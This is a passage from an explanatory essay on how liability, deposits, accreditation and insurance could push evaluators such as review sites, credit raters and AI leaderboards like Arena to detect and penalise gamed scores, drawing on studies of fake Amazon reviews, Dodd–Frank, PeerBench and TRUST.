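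Amazon acted more slowly and less visibly against fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the bought reviews, after more than 100 days on average. The reviews raised a product's ratings and sales only for a short time, so a seller could collect most of the gain before Amazon acted, which puts k close to 1 in the deterrence formula.

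Sellers pay Amazon a commission on each sale, including sales that fake reviews helped produce. Shoppers and honest sellers bore the loss. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that the fake reviews had mostly promoted poor products. Amazon may have been slow to delete the reviews because fakes are hard to detect, so the delay doesn't show that it wanted the commissions. But when it deleted them without notice, shoppers who had already bought the product didn't find out that the reviews were fake.

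Facebook, where the sellers found their reviewers, lost nothing when Amazon's ratings became less reliable. Yelp had a similar problem in 2023, when its staff made more than 1,300 reports to other platforms about people trading reviews and those platforms acted on only 54% of the incidents.

The phone cases fit the prediction that scorekeepers mainly announce what outsiders have already found. UL and Geekbench made their decisions after reports from a news site and a YouTuber, and a week of press coverage about Samsung. Yelp and SPEC did more of their own detection, but Yelp had little money at stake in any one warning, and SPEC acted after Intel had changed its compiler.

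### What liability did to credit ratings

After the financial crisis, American lawmakers tried to make evaluators pay. The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies over careless ratings and gave regulators more power to punish the agencies.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings afterward and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Their downgrades also became less informative, with bond and stock prices reacting less to them. These changes were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which the researchers took as a sign that Moody's and Standard & Poor's were protecting valuable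 reputations.

Comparing two periods can't fully separate the effects of the law from those of the crisis's aftermath. Dimitrov and colleagues found that neither the business cycle nor differences between firms explained the result, but agencies that had just suffered a scandal might have become more cautious even without the law.

Liability can produce false alarms because investors sue over a high rating that fails and rarely over a low rating that turns out to be unfair. Suppose an AI platform thinks there is a probability q that a score is gamed. If it lets a gamed score stand, it pays damages of D. If it wrongly rejects an honest one, it loses F in business and goodwill. The platform does better by rejecting the score if

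qD > (1 − q)F

or

q > F / (D + F)

If rejecting an honest score and accepting a gamed one each cost the platform $10 million, it rejects scores that are more likely than not to be gamed. If the damages for accepting a gamed score rise to $90 million, it rejects any score with more than a 10% chance of being gamed. Nine out of ten scores at that threshold are honest. Readers would then learn little from a rejection, and developers would have less reason to avoid gaming, since honest scores might be rejected too.

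An evaluator can also avoid liability by refusing to let others use its ratings. Dodd–Frank removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from liability as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in a formal offer to investors. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote the ratings. Some asset-backed securities could not be sold publicly without them, so within days the regulator suspended its requirement that offers include ratings.

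Arena could hardly lower a particular model's votes to protect itself, but it could delay publication or keep more scores marked as preliminary. A small nonprofit might stop publishing comparisons. If platforms were liable only for publishing scores they knew were false or skipping checks they had promised, they would have less reason to reject honest scores, but readers would bear the loss when a careful platform was fooled.

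### Deposits that cheats would forfeit

A deposit makes a penalty easier to collect because the payer has already handed over the money. Two recent designs for AI evaluation use deposits, but neither takes them from the developers whose models are being scored.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform called PeerBench. Contributors write secret tests and run them on registered models, and reviewers judge the quality of the tests. Before a test starts, its contributor submits a digital fingerprint of it so that any later changes can be detected. Models face each test once, and the platform publishes tests when it retires them. Contributors and reviewers put down deposits, which the platform can take for malicious tests or persistent disagreement with the consensus. A developer caught using leaked questions faces disqualification rather than the loss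 of a deposit.

Those deposits could deter a test author from selling questions to a developer, but the developer risks only its place in the ranking. A deposit from the developer in the earlier example would have to exceed $40 million to deter it. An honest developer would get the money back, losing only about $0.5 million in interest over three months at a 5% rate. But a start-up might not be able to raise $40 million, and PeerBench aims to let small laboratories compete on equal terms with large companies. Deposits could vary with the developer's likely gain, though someone would have to estimate it.

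The other design pays auditors for agreeing with one another. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for auditing AI systems and running leaderboards. Auditors deposit digital tokens, examine part of a model's work and secretly vote to pass or fail it. It passes if auditors with about two-thirds of the deposits vote for it. In the paper's example, an auditor who votes with the consensus earns 6, while one who votes against it can lose 8. The probability of that loss ranges from 20% for auditors with the best records to 50% for those with the worst.

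Even at the highest penalty rate, an honest auditor who disagrees with the consensus 30% of the time earns 3 per vote on average (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8), while an auditor who always votes against the consensus loses 4.

But the consensus can be wrong. Suppose an expert auditor spots a new form of gaming and thinks the other auditors have only a 10% chance of seeing it. At the highest penalty rate, an honest vote to fail the model loses 3 on average, while a dishonest vote to pass it earns 5. Secret voting stops auditors from copying one another, but an expert can still guess what the majority will miss. The scheme therefore discourages auditors from reporting new methods of gaming, which are the hardest to detect. Paying auditors according to later, independent tests would avoid this but would cost more.

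Someone also has to decide when a deposit is forfeited. A platform that kept the money would profit from false accusations. PeerBench would distribute it among honest contributors, which would give them a similar but weaker incentive to accuse others falsely. An outside arbitrator and a right of appeal would help, and UL already lets manufacturers appeal.

### Accreditation, insurance and the law

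A regulator could penalise careless evaluators without making them compensate every reader. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit body that oversees American accounting firms. It would hold AI safety auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. A similar body for leaderboards could also repeat a sample of scores, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. These back-checks would raise the chance of exposure, which could make policing more profitable than not policing, even without a larger penalty.

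Revoking accreditation is a severe penalty, but a regulator may hesitate to use it when there are few qualified evaluators. After Arthur Andersen's collapse, for example, the loss of another large accounting firm would have been hard to accept. The threat of a smaller penalty is more believable. In Gujarat, the least accurate auditors lost part of their fee but could keep working. Losing accreditation also hurts an evaluator only if the accreditation is valuable, and Arena makes money without any.

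Brundage and colleagues also want governments to clarify when insurance covers harm from AI and to require developers that sell to them to carry it. That insurance would pay for damage done by AI systems, but not for a buyer's losses from relying on a false score. Insuring scores would be difficult because a buyer would have to show how much worse the chosen model was than the one it would otherwise have bought. Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder.

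In *Post-Enron Reform*, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen (2002) proposed improving audits by having companies buy insurance against investors' losses from false accounts, with the insurer hiring and paying the auditor. The insurer would want an accurate audit because it would have to pay for losses caused by mistakes. An AI developer could buy similar insurance for its advertised scores, with the insurer choosing who tested them. A high premium would warn readers that the insurer doubted a score. However, an insurer would need years of claims to set premiums well, and AI models change much faster.

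As of December 2026, no AI law or leading bill in the United States or the European Union appears to make a public leaderboard pay for a gamed score. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires some high-risk AI systems to be approved by an independent assessor, known as a notified body. The assessor must generally carry liability insurance, and authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breaks its duties. These duties concern whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so they don't apply to a company that ranks chatbots.

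The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews puts the cost mainly on the people who buy and sell them. It allows fines for businesses that knowingly buy fake reviews but generally exempts websites that merely host reviews. A leaderboard that knowingly published a false score could still face a case under ordinary laws against fraud or deceptive business practices. Those laws are much less likely to apply to a platform that openly permits private testing or never checks whether the ranked model is the one on sale.
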